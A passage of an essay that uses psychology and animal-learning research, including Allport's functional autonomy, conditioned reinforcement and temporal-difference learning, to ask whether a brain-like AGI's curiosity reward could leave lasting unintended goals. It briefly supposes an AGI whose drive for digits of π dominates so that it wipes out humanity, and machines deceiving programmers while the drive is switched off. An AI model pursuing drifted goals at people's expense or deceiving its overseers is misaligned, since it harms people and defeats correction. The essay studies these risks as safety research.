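# When means become ends: what human motives suggest about curiosity in a brain-like AGI

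## The question and the terms it needs

People often want something at first only as a means to an end, and later come to want it for its own sake. A student takes a course in number theory because her degree requires one more mathematics credit. Ten years later, she has the degree and a job in insurance, but she still spends Sunday evenings working on problems about prime numbers for no pay. Much the same happens with money, crafts and lines of research. Psychologists have several explanations for this. One of the best known is Gordon Allport's thesis of functional autonomy, which holds that an adult motive can persist independently of the motive it grew from.

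A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect programmers to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can, and expect it to learn in roughly the way a brain does. Such a machine may need a built-in reward for curiosity before it can learn much. Its programmers would care about the curiosity only as a means to building a machine that cures diseases or designs solar cells. But a machine that earned its early rewards by finding patterns in prime numbers might come to value prime numbers, and might go on valuing them long after the curiosity had served its purpose. How likely is that, and how much can we learn about it from the human cases?

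### Final and instrumental wants

A person has a final want when they want something for its own sake, and an instrumental want when they want something only because they expect it to bring about something else. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, gives examples of both in its entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*. Wanting to get into a car is instrumental, since hardly anyone enjoys opening car doors and people do it to drive somewhere. Wanting to eat chocolate for the pleasure of it is a final want.

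Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, explain how a desire and a belief together cause a further, instrumental desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce another desire, and so on until she starts walking. The chain can't run in a circle or go back forever, so it must begin with a desire that doesn't come from this kind of reasoning. Such desires are final, or "ultimate" in Doris and colleagues' term.

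Their definition counts a desire as instrumental if means-end reasoning produces it or sustains it. In the espresso case, it does both. In the number theorist's case, reasoning about course credits produced her desire to study, but no such reasoning sustains it today. The definition still counts her desire as instrumental, which is a problem here. It makes more sense to classify a desire by what sustains it now and treat its origin separately. Piccinini and Schulz, whose 2019 work Doris and colleagues discuss, draw a similar line between what a desire is for and what mechanism produced it. On their account, learning from reward, a process so old that sea slugs have it, can leave an organism with ultimate desires, so a history of reward does not by itself make a desire instrumental.

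Nobody can tell which kind of want the student has by watching her study while the course is still running. Psychologists met the same problem when they asked whether people ever help others for the others' sake. Helping usually benefits the helper too, through praise, relief or a clear conscience, so the act fits both explanations. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in a psychology magazine, compares this to "one equation with two unknowns." Asking people doesn't solve the problem, because they often do not know their own ultimate goals or will not admit to them. It does help to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves one of the candidate goals. If the student is still interested after the grades are in, the grade was not her ultimate goal.

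Experimenters have used this logic in more than half a dozen studies, letting people see someone suffering and varying how easily they could leave. People who felt little empathy helped less when leaving was easy, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to stop feeling bad. People who felt a lot of empathy still helped at a high rate when leaving was easy, so they were evidently not helping to relieve their own distress.

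The test has limits. Each removal rules out only one candidate goal. A student who keeps working after the grades are in may be hoping for a letter of recommendation, and ruling that out takes another test. Behavior can also continue because the person hasn't yet learned that the goal is gone. A man who doesn't know the espresso bar has closed will still walk to Main Street the next day, without having acquired a final want for the walk. Researchers who study animal learning address part of this problem with a devaluation test, in which they make the original reward worthless and check whether the animal still seeks the means.

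### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, has a similar distinction. The score is the reward, and a rule called the reward function determines when the program receives it. The program learns a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation.

Lecturers at Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, teach the difference between reward and value with an agent that moves around a small grid. The reward function gives −0.04 points for each step, +1 for reaching the good exit and −1 for reaching the bad one. Stepping onto a square beside the good exit earns the same −0.04 as any other step, but that square has a high value because a large reward is one move away. A chess player makes the same kind of judgment when giving up a piece for a winning position.

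Value is thus a means to reward, yet it guides the agent's choices. Course slides from UNC Charlotte, based on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, include the remark that "we care more about values than rewards." Once the agent has learned that a square is good, it can look up the square's value instead of working out again where the square leads. By Arbital's criterion, a preference is terminal if the agent derives it locally, without tracing further consequences, so a stored value looks rather like a terminal preference. But the value was learned as a forecast of reward, and further learning should lower it if the reward stops coming. Which description fits better depends on what happens to the value after the reward has gone.

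### A brain in two parts

The idea of a brain-like AGI used here comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem consists chiefly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It "learns from scratch," meaning that its outputs are of little use at birth and it gradually builds a model of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genome. It runs reflexes and supplies the innate drives, which are the rewards that make it good to eat when hungry and bad to be in pain.

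A neuroscience researcher writing in the magazine *Asterisk* describes this as evolution building a teacher inside the same brain as the learner. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering systems reward different things.

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of prime numbers, scientists or professional embarrassment. People learn these concepts, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to hold them. Byrnes explains how a fixed set of drives can still make people care about such things through a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes whatever the person is currently thinking and predicts some signal that the Steering Subsystem is about to send. One of them predicts reward, and Byrnes (2026) explains in *The technical alignment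 problem* that this is the value function. It evaluates plans as well as situations. If the thought "I'll spend this evening on number theory" scores well, the person is inclined to do it.

On this view, every human desire, including the desire for justice or knowledge, comes directly or indirectly from the innate drives. Byrnes supports this claim in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never develop a purpose of its own. Since nobody is born with a drive for number theory, the student's interest in it must have been learned, starting from drives that are not specifically for number theory.

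The writer in *Asterisk* finds Byrnes's theory promising but far from validated in its details. In its support, the writer cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect intricate built-in instructions if Byrnes is right. Byrnes himself names a tradition that would reject learning from scratch, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised innate modules. The worry about curiosity can still apply if Byrnes is wrong on some of these points, because it requires an agent with a built-in reward and a learned value function but no particular anatomy.

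Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could be more or less. Today's most prominent AI systems are large language models, which developers first train to predict text. Byrnes does not expect them to lead to AGI. If he is wrong about that, his model of the brain may be of little use to AI safety, as the *Asterisk* writer acknowledges.

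### Why build in curiosity?

A curiosity reward is an innate drive that gives an agent reward for novelty, surprise or progress in understanding. Unlike most rewards that programmers use, it depends on what the agent already knows, so the same discovery may bring a large reward the first time and none the hundredth. A chess program's reward, by contrast, depends on who won, which anyone can tell from the board.

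Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need an innate curiosity drive because, at the start of training, its value function is random and its model of the world is empty. An experienced engineer looks for new information because she has learned that it helps her design solar cells. An untrained AGI cannot reason this way, because it does not yet know that information is useful or that solar cells exist. Something has to push it to explore before it has learned any reason to. Evolution seems to have produced a similar drive in animals, which find play and exploration rewarding long before the skills they practise are useful.

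The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the machine learns from scratch. A developer who began with a network already trained on human writing would have less need to build in curiosity, and might leave it out. For a machine that does learn from scratch, the case seems strong, though it rests on reasoning about a design that no one has yet completed.

The same reasoning implies that the need is temporary. Byrnes argues that once the machine knows enough to seek information for the sake of its other goals, programmers can probably turn the drive off, which should eventually make the machine more capable. He is less confident that they will pick the right moment, since they might have to find it by trial and error with machines that could be trying to deceive them. If they leave the drive on too long, he warns, a machine fascinated by patterns in the digits of π might wipe out humanity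 to make room for supercomputers that calculate more digits.

### Attachment, persistence and dominance

In Byrnes's π example, the curiosity reward is still running, and the machine is doing what that reward reinforces. Turning the drive off in time would seem to prevent this. But the human cases suggest that the machine might keep valuing digits of π even after the drive is gone, which may be harder to prevent. This would be curiosity goal drift, which here means a change in an agent's goals in which things first valued through a curiosity reward become lasting ends its designers did not intend.

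That worry contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Attachment means that a learned concept gains value. For example, an agent forms the concept "number theory," gets curiosity reward from thinking about it, and then places a higher value on plans that involve it. To show this, an experimenter would compare the agent's choices before and after the rewarding experience, holding other activities equal. In a machine, the experimenter could also read the value estimate directly. Finding attachment would not be alarming, because it is how such an agent learns anything.

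Persistence means that the value outlasts its source. For a person, the source might be a course grade. For the AGI, it is the curiosity reward, which programmers can set to zero, an advantage psychologists don't have. They would then need to give the agent enough further experience for its old estimates to adjust. Otherwise it might keep studying only because those estimates were out of date, like the man outside the closed espresso bar. They would also need to check that the studying wasn't just a means to another goal. An AGI that wants to cure cancer has good reason to increase its knowledge, and Byrnes lists this among the subgoals that very different final goals have in common. Continued study of number theory would therefore prove little if it helped with the cancer research. It would be strong evidence of persistence if the agent kept returning to number theory when the curiosity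 reward was off, the work served none of its other goals, and no other reward had taken over.

Dominance means that the value overrides other goals. The insurance worker with her Sunday problems shows persistence without dominance, as long as she puts the problems aside when a friend needs help. Someone who loses a job and a marriage to the same problems shows both. Dominance can also occur without persistence. The machine in the π example sacrifices everything to its curiosity, but nothing in the example suggests that the obsession would survive without the drive. An experimenter could test for dominance by making the agent give up other goals to pursue the activity. For example, the agent might be able to pursue number theory only at the expense of its assigned task, and the experimenter would then increase how much of the task it has to sacrifice. If the agent drops number theory as soon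 as it delays the cancer research, its interest isn't dominant. The agent is dangerous if it continues even when doing so harms people.

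## Functional autonomy: motives that outlive their origin

The Harvard personality psychologist Gordon Allport described a student much like the number theorist. The student takes up a field because his college requires it, it pleases his parents or the class meets at a convenient hour. He ends up absorbed in the subject, perhaps for life. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport argued that adult motives generally develop this way. Each grows out of an earlier motive, in a chain that leads back to the instincts or bodily tensions of infancy. But as the person matures, the later motive stops depending on the earlier one, and the bond that remains is "historical, not functional." Allport compared this to a tree, whose life is continuous with that of its seed although the seed no longer feeds it.

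Allport's thesis makes one claim about how adult motives began and another about what keeps them going now. Few of his opponents would have denied that adult motives have a history, but they disputed the second claim. To support it, he needed cases in which the original motive had disappeared and the person carried on with the activity anyway.

### From mechanisms to drives

Allport took the core of the idea from the American psychologist Robert Woodworth, whose *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) distinguished a mechanism, a way of getting something done, from a drive, which sets mechanisms going. When a dog hunts, its readiness to seize the prey is the drive. It sets off the tracking and keeps the dog from stopping to greet another dog. Woodworth thought that a drive is just a mechanism that is already active and is stimulating others, so any mechanism might become a drive.

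Woodworth applied this to people too. A man may go into a line of business for the money, then grow interested in its problems as he learns to handle them. People who set out to move a heavy stone have some practical reason for it, but once they start, the job turns into a contest with the stone. Woodworth believed that hunger, fear and sex still motivate people alongside these new drives. Allport emphasized the break with the past more and made it the rule for mature personality as a whole.

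That set Allport against the two leading theories of motivation at the time. William McDougall held that a few inborn instincts, shared by everyone, supply the energy for everything people do. According to Allport, McDougall's theory traced a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care for her children to the same parental instinct. Freud's followers traced a great range of adult interests to the sexual instinct. Allport objected that theorists disagreed about which motives were basic, and that no list seemed able to cover the endless variety of things people want.

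The argument from variety is weak, because a short list of drives can produce many different wants in people with different experiences, as in Steven Byrnes's model of the brain. Allport claimed that a desire can persist without support from the drives it came from. He could still agree with Byrnes that every desire traces back to innate drives.

### Sailors, workmen and rats

Much of Allport's evidence consists of everyday examples. A former sailor, now a wealthy banker, still craves the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living. A young mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the law and the neighbours, and years later she stands by him even though he has become a criminal and drains her savings. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job. The workman is the most persuasive example, because he keeps his high standards even though they now cost him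 money.

These examples describe types of people, though, and nobody had checked what a real sailor or workman was getting out of the activity. In several of them, someone longs for a thing he is away from, like the banker in his office who misses the sea or the musician kept from his instrument. A banker who hasn't sailed for years has had no chance to find out whether the sea still gives him what it once did. He is less able to find out than the man outside the closed espresso bar, who at least still goes there.

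Allport also pointed to phobias, tics and stammers that survive psychoanalysis. The writer W. E. Leonard traced his intense phobia back to a childhood fright from a locomotive but remained afraid. Allport concluded that such symptoms have become independent of their roots. But finding out how a fear began does not remove whatever sustains it today. Someone who avoids what he fears, for example, gets relief each time and never learns that it is harmless.

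The animal experiments are better evidence in one respect, because the experimenters knew the original motive and could take it away. In one study that Allport cited, rats learned a habit while hungry and often performed it later with full stomachs. In another, rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. Willard Olson painted rats' ears twice, four days apart, with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. The rats began cleaning their ears much more than untreated rats. A month after the experiment began, Olson could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, yet the rats were still cleaning their ears very often.

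Olson's study is the strongest of the three, since he had a comparison group and confirmed that the irritation was gone. It shows that behavior can outlast its cause by weeks, though Allport acknowledged that it left open whether the ear-cleaning was permanent. It doesn't show that the rats wanted to clean their ears, because a habit can persist without any desire behind it. For example, Allport's own list includes a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Few people would conclude that the mollusc has come to value burrowing for its own sake.

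Allport's example of a student who becomes absorbed in a required subject rests on studies that found a correlation between ability and interest. He took this to mean that a skill learned for some outside reason turns into an interest. The correlation fits that account, but it would also appear if people practiced what already interested them and became good at it. His factory example comes closer to a proper test, because workers who sped up when employers offered special incentives kept up the faster pace after employers withdrew them. But Allport named no study and didn't say how long the effect lasted. The workers may also have feared the consequences of slowing down, and their speed doesn't show that they cared about the work.

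### Interrupted tasks

Allport's most rigorous evidence about people came from experiments inspired by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who proposed that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Bluma Zeigarnik tested this in 1927 by giving people a series of small tasks and interrupting them on about half. They later recalled more of the interrupted tasks than the completed ones. A year later, Maria Ovsiankina reported that people went back to interrupted tasks without prompting when they had the chance. Allport took this to mean that an unfinished task can motivate people by itself, without a deeper motive such as rivalry or self-assertion.

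Only half of this evidence has held up. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined results from 59 publications on the two effects. Zeigarnik had divided the number of interrupted tasks each person recalled by the number of completed tasks they recalled, then averaged these ratios and got 1.9. That method exaggerates the effect. If one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, and another does the reverse, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they recalled twelve tasks of each kind. Ghibellini and Meier preferred to average the counts before dividing, which lowered Zeigarnik's figure to 1.61. Across 38 publications the figure was 0.99, which means that people generally remember interrupted and completed tasks about equally well.

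Ovsiankina's effect did better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, with rates in individual studies ranging from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier describe this as well above a chance rate of 50%, though they acknowledge that a baseline is hard to calculate. It isn't clear why 50% should be the benchmark, since someone left alone with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle may return to it for lack of anything else to do. Some experimenters left the room, while others gave people a new task and recorded how strongly they resisted it. The tendency to resume looks real, but its exact strength is unknown.

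Resumption studies also can't show that an activity survives without its original motive, as functional autonomy requires. Zeigarnik noted that her participants worked out of duty to the experimenter, out of ambition or because they liked the tasks. Participants in a resumption study probably have similar reasons, all of which can still be present when they return to the work.

Ghibellini and Meier describe two later experiments that raise further problems. In 1982, McGraw and Fiala had 40 students work on a jigsaw puzzle, and told some of them beforehand that they would be paid for taking part. The students who expected money were less likely to resume the puzzle after an interruption. McGraw and Fiala concluded that the payment had replaced the goal of finishing with the goal of participating. The study was small and used only one puzzle, but it counts against the idea that doing something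 as a means to a reward tends to make it an end.

In 1986, Reeve and colleagues had students solve puzzles against a competitor. They measured whether the students returned to an interrupted puzzle and, as a sign of interest, how long they then worked on it. Letting students win increased both, but had a larger effect on interest. Students also showed interest in the puzzles after completing them. The urge to finish therefore seems to differ from interest in the activity. Curiosity goal drift concerns interest, because an agent that only wanted to finish a proof would stop when the proof was done.

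### Why walking does not become a passion

McDougall raised an objection to Woodworth in 1920 that applies equally to Allport. If mechanisms can become drives, practice should strengthen those drives, so the skills people have practised most should motivate them most. But people walk, talk and dress in order to do other things, however expert they become.

Allport thought this objection required a change in the theory. He decided that a skill acts as a drive only while it is still developing. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive. Once the skill becomes automatic, the person uses it only to serve other motives. The interests that last are the ones nobody can complete. A scholar never runs out of problems and a craftsman never perfects his craft, so a slight dissatisfaction keeps each of them working.

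Allport presented this as a correction to Woodworth, but Woodworth had said nearly the same thing in 1918. In his account, a mechanism acts as a drive once it is fairly effective but not yet fully automatic. The businessman stays interested in his business only until the work becomes routine. Woodworth's explanation was that people enjoy overcoming difficulties, but find easy tasks boring and impossible ones annoying.

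Calculating the digits of π never ends, so on Allport's version it could hold someone's interest indefinitely, whereas on Woodworth's version the person would get bored once the calculation became routine. A curiosity reward for progress in understanding is closer to Woodworth's version, since the reward stops when there is nothing left to learn.

The amendment answers McDougall, but it undermines much of Allport's other evidence. Ear-cleaning in rats, nervous tics and a faster working pace are automatic habits, which should have no driving force under the amended theory. Allport also admitted in a footnote that some people seem to like walking or talking for its own sake, long after they have mastered it. If a craftsman keeps working because he enjoys improving, or because his imperfections bother him, something in the present sustains his interest. That makes it harder to tell Allport's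 theory from its main rival.

### When new rewards replace the old one

The rival explanation is that other rewards have replaced the old motive. The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, but a day at sea may now give him exercise, good company and a rest from the bank. The workman may enjoy his reputation, and the student may enjoy solving problems. If this is right, none of these interests has to sustain itself, and each would presumably fade if the new rewards stopped.

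Allport did discuss one explanation of this type. The psychologist Edwin Holt had suggested that surrounding conditions can become triggers for an activity. For example, an angler who has always fished in fine June weather may feel like fishing whenever his thermometer at home shows a warm day. Allport replied that this makes people's interests depend on chance events, when in fact people look for opportunities to pursue their interests and push distractions aside. That is a good reply to Holt, but it doesn't count against the broader explanation, because an angler who finds fishing rewarding has good reason to look for a river.

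A better defence comes from McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, which argued that people mostly don't strive for things in order to get pleasure. They strive first, and feel pleasure when the striving goes well. By this reasoning, the banker may enjoy sailing because he wants to sail, in which case his enjoyment is a poor explanation of why he wants to. McDougall is probably right about many cases, which is a reason to be cautious about citing enjoyment as a hidden reward. His argument works less well for rewards that are separable from the activity, such as company. If the banker stops sailing when his friends move away, he probably wanted the company.

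The dispute is less sharp than it first appears, because Allport could accept the rival explanation of the banker and still call the banker's motive autonomous. *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973) quotes Allport's 1961 textbook, which defines a motive as functionally autonomous if the tensions behind it differ in kind from the tensions it grew out of. A banker who used to sail for wages and now sails for company meets this definition, since he is independent of his original motive, though not of reward in general.

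The banker's motive would still not count as persistent, because another reward has taken over. Either persistence or a change of rewards could explain most of Allport's human examples. People have many innate drives, so an activity that loses the support of one can easily gain the support of another. An AGI whose programmers had switched off its curiosity reward, by contrast, would have only the other rewards they had given it. If human interests survive mainly because new rewards replace the old ones, the AGI's interest in number theory should fade unless one of its remaining rewards supports it.

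David McClelland suggested another explanation in the title of a 1942 paper, *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon*. Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the expected reward repeatedly fails to come. On this view, a motive may look autonomous only because it hasn't finished fading. The animal evidence fits, since the mollusc kept its rhythm for days and the rats took the long path for a time. Allport's claim that the sailor's longing grows stronger over the years would count against this view, but only if someone measured the longing in a man who kept going to sea and kept finding it unrewarding. Slow fading is a plausible explanation for leftover habits. It is less plausible for a hobby that someone practises every week for thirty years, which replacement rewards seem more likely to explain.

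### Taking motives at face value

The philosopher Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory in 1940, after Allport had read and corrected the first draft. The two became friends and kept arguing until Allport died in 1967. According to Connelly, a central issue was how a person stays unified over a lifetime. If each motive becomes independent of its origin, it's hard to see what holds the motives together.

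In his 1940 reply, Allport thought it more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone could prove that an instinct or a childhood fixation was behind it, and he noted that such proof rarely appeared. This rule is a sensible protection against far-fetched Freudian interpretations. But researchers on altruism found that people often don't know their own ultimate goals, so a motive's face value isn't strong evidence of what sustains it. The rule also leaves out the possibility that an ordinary reward in the person's current life explains the behavior.

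By 1961, Allport had divided functional autonomy into two kinds. Perseverative autonomy covers behavior that keeps itself going for a while after its original motive has gone, such as routines, addictions and the habits of the rats. Propriate autonomy covers interests, sentiments and values that belong to a person's sense of self, which Allport called the proprium. These guide what the person notices, remembers and thinks about. Together they form a self-image or style of life that is also functionally autonomous. This gave Allport at least an outline of an answer to Bertocci's question about unity.

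Boeree's *Gordon Allport* gives simple examples of both. A teenager starts smoking to rebel and goes on smoking as an adult because he can't quit. A child whose parents punished her for selfishness grows into a generous woman who values generosity. The smoker is a poor example of a motive without support, because nicotine rewards him every day. Allport argued in 1937 that smokers also crave the ritual and the regular distraction, but those are present rewards too. The generous woman is closer to what Allport had in mind, and to the number theorist. Her case is much harder to test, because generosity brings gratitude and self-esteem.

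The split partly fixes the problem the amendment created. Automatic habits that persist now go under one heading, and unfinished lifelong interests go under the other. The split also means that we can learn little about the second kind from evidence for the first. The rat experiments concern habits that last for days or weeks, but Allport thought the second, propriate kind was the important one.

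### Can the thesis be tested?

By Connelly's account, Allport listed several things that are not functionally autonomous, including basic drives, reflexes and childhood fixations, but admitted that one can't always tell whether a given motive belongs among them. His working criterion was that a motive is autonomous to the extent that it seeks new goals. A banker who sails for company can meet this criterion as easily as one who sails for the sake of sailing, so it doesn't distinguish a motive sustained by a replacement reward from one that persists without it.

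Allport also failed to explain how autonomy arises. He wrote that it comes about because it is the core of "the purposive nature of man," and that a clear understanding would have to wait for more knowledge of the brain. Saying that people keep pursuing things because they are purposive only restates that they persist, so the critics who call functional autonomy a redescription are right about its account of mechanism.

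The thesis still makes a testable claim, that people can go on wanting something after the original reason has gone. An experimenter could pay people to learn a craft, then stop the payments and make sure everyone knew they had stopped for good. She would leave the tools available for months so that any habit had time to fade. Participants would differ in whether they worked alone or in company, and in whether they could see their skill improving. If people dropped the craft when they worked alone or could no longer see any progress, replacement rewards would be the better explanation. If they kept it up without pay, company or visible progress, that would be good evidence of persistence. Allport's amendment adds the prediction that the people who had fully mastered the craft would be the first to give it up. None of the human studies he cited in 1937 came close to this design.

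## How a means acquires value through learning, and when it loses it

Allport never explained how a means turns into an end, but psychologists who studied animal learning had part of an answer. If a light regularly comes on just before a hungry rat gets food, the rat will later press a lever that only turns on the light. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, something that rewards behavior because it has accompanied an earlier reward.

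Tokens work in a similar way. In the 1930s, John Wolfe and John Cowles found that chimpanzees would work and learn new tasks for tokens they could later trade for food. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* defines a token as an object that has symbolic meaning but no value of its own, and gains value from what the animal gets in exchange. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys can judge the combined value of several tokens, though in other experiments monkeys failed to plan ahead when using them.

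This is good evidence that the chimpanzees were attached to the tokens, but weak evidence that they wanted them for their own sake, since the tokens could still be exchanged for food. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, raises the same doubt about the rat, which may press the lever because it still expects food to follow the light. To find out, an experimenter has to see whether the behavior continues once the food stops coming or the animal no longer wants it.

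### The temporal-difference rule

Reinforcement learning has a standard rule for how a value function learns, and the rule makes a prediction about this. After each step, the agent compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the situation it has just moved to, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's current estimates for the two situations. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and a γ of 1 means no discounting. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The agent then corrects its old estimate:

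V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means "becomes," and the learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

Suppose an agent can put a token into a machine and get food worth 1. Nothing else follows the food, so V(s′) is 0. The learning rate is 0.2 and there is no discounting. The token's value starts at 0. The first exchange produces an error of 1, which raises the token's value to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8, which raises it to 0.36. After ten exchanges the value is about 0.89.

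Now suppose the agent finds a lever that delivers a token. Pressing it brings no food, so r is 0, but it takes the agent from a situation worth nothing to one worth 0.89. The error is therefore 0.89, and the value of being at the lever rises to about 0.18. The agent has learned to value the lever from the token alone, which is conditioned reinforcement. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes how learned predictions of reward act as rewards themselves.

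If the machine then stops giving food, the token's value falls from 0.89 to 0.71 after the first failed exchange, to about 0.10 after ten, and to about 0.01 after twenty. An agent that follows this rule and keeps trying to use its tokens will lose interest in them about as fast as it became interested.

An agent that plans from a model of the world works out the token's value when it needs to, instead of storing it. It knows that the token goes into the machine, that the machine gives food and that food is worth 1. Once it learns that the machine is empty, the token's value drops to zero before any exchange has failed. Calculating the value this way is more accurate but takes more computation, which Rigoli suggests may be why brains evolved to store values.

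A third agent has learned that tokens are worth 0.89, but it hoards them, so it never finds out when the machine breaks. Holding a token leads only to still holding it a moment later, with no reward in between. With no discounting, the prediction error is therefore zero and the value stays at 0.89 forever. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, ten such steps lower it only to 0.87. Someone who saves money and never spends it is in a similar position.

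### Making the food worthless

A cue that regularly comes before food can affect an animal in at least three ways. The animal may use the cue to forecast food, as the planning agent does. The cue may have a stored value, like the token's 0.89. The cue may also be attractive in itself, so that the animal approaches and touches it. Neuroscientists call this attraction incentive salience.

A devaluation test can distinguish a forecast from a stored value, because only the forecast should stop motivating an animal as soon as the food loses its value. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran this test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*. They repeatedly gave rats a cue followed by sugar water, then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Even after that, the rats pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water.

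Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result. They taught 11 rats that a cue meant flavored sucrose pellets. One group then got lithium chloride right after eating the pellets, until they refused to eat them. The other group got lithium chloride and pellets on different days, so they still liked the pellets. Each rat could then use a lever or a chain. One turned on the food cue for a second, and the other turned on a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue than for the control cue, and devaluing the pellets made no significant difference. A moderate difference could have gone undetected with only 11 rats, but Burke and colleagues found no effect of devaluation in another 12 rats either.

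They also created a cue that did little more than predict which food was coming. Five rats learned, for example, that one light meant banana pellets and another meant grape pellets, which they liked equally. The experimenters then played a sound along with the grape light but delivered banana pellets. The rats already expected something just as good, so the only new thing they could learn from the sound was the flavor. They pressed for this sound about as much as for an ordinary food cue. In a related experiment, however, rats stopped pressing for such a sound altogether once the food had lost its value. An animal can therefore work for a cue because of what it predicts, but it stops when it no longer wants the predicted outcome.

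Rigoli concludes from Parkinson and colleagues' experiment that the cue had become valuable in itself and not as a means to food. That fairly describes the rats' behavior at the time, but it doesn't mean the value would last. The rats may have been working from an old estimate of the cue's value, as the temporal-difference agent would at first if someone poisoned the food.

Longer tests favor this interpretation. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a conditioned reinforcer if no innate reward follows it. Singh and colleagues contrast this with the opportunity to explore, which keeps motivating animals without any such pairing. This is one reason psychologists concluded that curiosity is an innate drive and not something animals learn from being fed. It also means that the persistence of curiosity is poor evidence of how long animals will keep valuing the things they learned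 to value through it.

### Cues learned from other cues

Animals can also learn to value a cue that has never come before food. In second-order conditioning, an experimenter first presents a light followed by food, then a tone followed by the light but no food. The tone gets its value from the light, much as the lever got its value from the token.

Rizley and Rescorla used this method with fear in 1972. Rats learned to fear one cue because a shock followed it, and then a second cue because the first followed it. The experimenters then presented the first cue alone until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second. Experiments with food, including Holland and Rescorla's in 1975, had a similar outcome. According to Rigoli, when the experimenters devalued the food, for example by letting the animals eat their fill, the animals stopped responding to the light but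 kept responding to the tone.

The temporal-difference rule can explain why the tone kept its value after the light that gave it that value lost its own, though the result looks a lot like functional autonomy. The rule changes the value of a situation only when the agent has just been in it. Presenting the light alone lowers the light's value but not the tone's, because the tone hasn't sounded and the animals have had no chance to correct its value. Suppose the tone is worth 0.6 and the light has dropped to 0.1. The next time the light follows the tone, the error is −0.5 and, with a learning rate of 0.2, the tone's value falls to 0.5. More trials of this kind would bring it down to the level of the light.

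The findings for the light seem hard to reconcile with Parkinson and colleagues' result, because here the animals stopped responding to the cue that came directly before the food. Rigoli argues that a single cue can be both a means and an end. The animals responded to the light mostly because they expected food, so they stopped once the food was devalued. But when animals work to turn on such a cue, its stored value can also motivate them. Nobody has yet tested whether animals will work to turn on a second-order cue after the food has lost its value.

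Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, showed that a cue can lead an animal to expect food without having a stored value of its own. They played 22 rats one sound followed by another, before either had been paired with food, and then followed the second sound with sucrose pellets. When the rats later heard the first sound, they went to look for food, yet they pressed a lever to hear it no more than they did for a control sound. Another 15 rats went through the two stages of training in the opposite order, so the second sound already predicted food when it was paired with the first. These rats did work to hear the first sound.

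The rule predicts this difference. A sound gains value when something valuable follows it, and in the 22 rats the later sound had no value yet when it followed the earlier one. So knowing that one thing leads to another isn't enough to give the first thing value. The number theorist may have known that the course would lead to a degree, but on this account she also needed to experience something rewarding while doing number theory, or soon afterwards, for it to gain value.

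Nearly all of this research uses lights, sounds and levers, so it isn't clear how far it applies to abstract ideas such as number theory. Rigoli suggests that the brain may generalize from several concrete things it has learned to value. For example, someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might come to value respect for tradition as such. He says this is speculative and untested.

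### When correction fails

If stored values last only until experience corrects them, how long they last depends on how often an animal gets the relevant experience. Dayan (2001), in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes an experiment by Balleine and colleagues that shows how specific that experience may have to be. Hungry rats learned to perform two actions in a row to get a food pellet. The experimenters then let some rats eat their fill of ordinary food and tested all of them without pellets. The full rats did much less of the second action, which had delivered the pellet. But they performed the first action as often as the hungry rats, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full.

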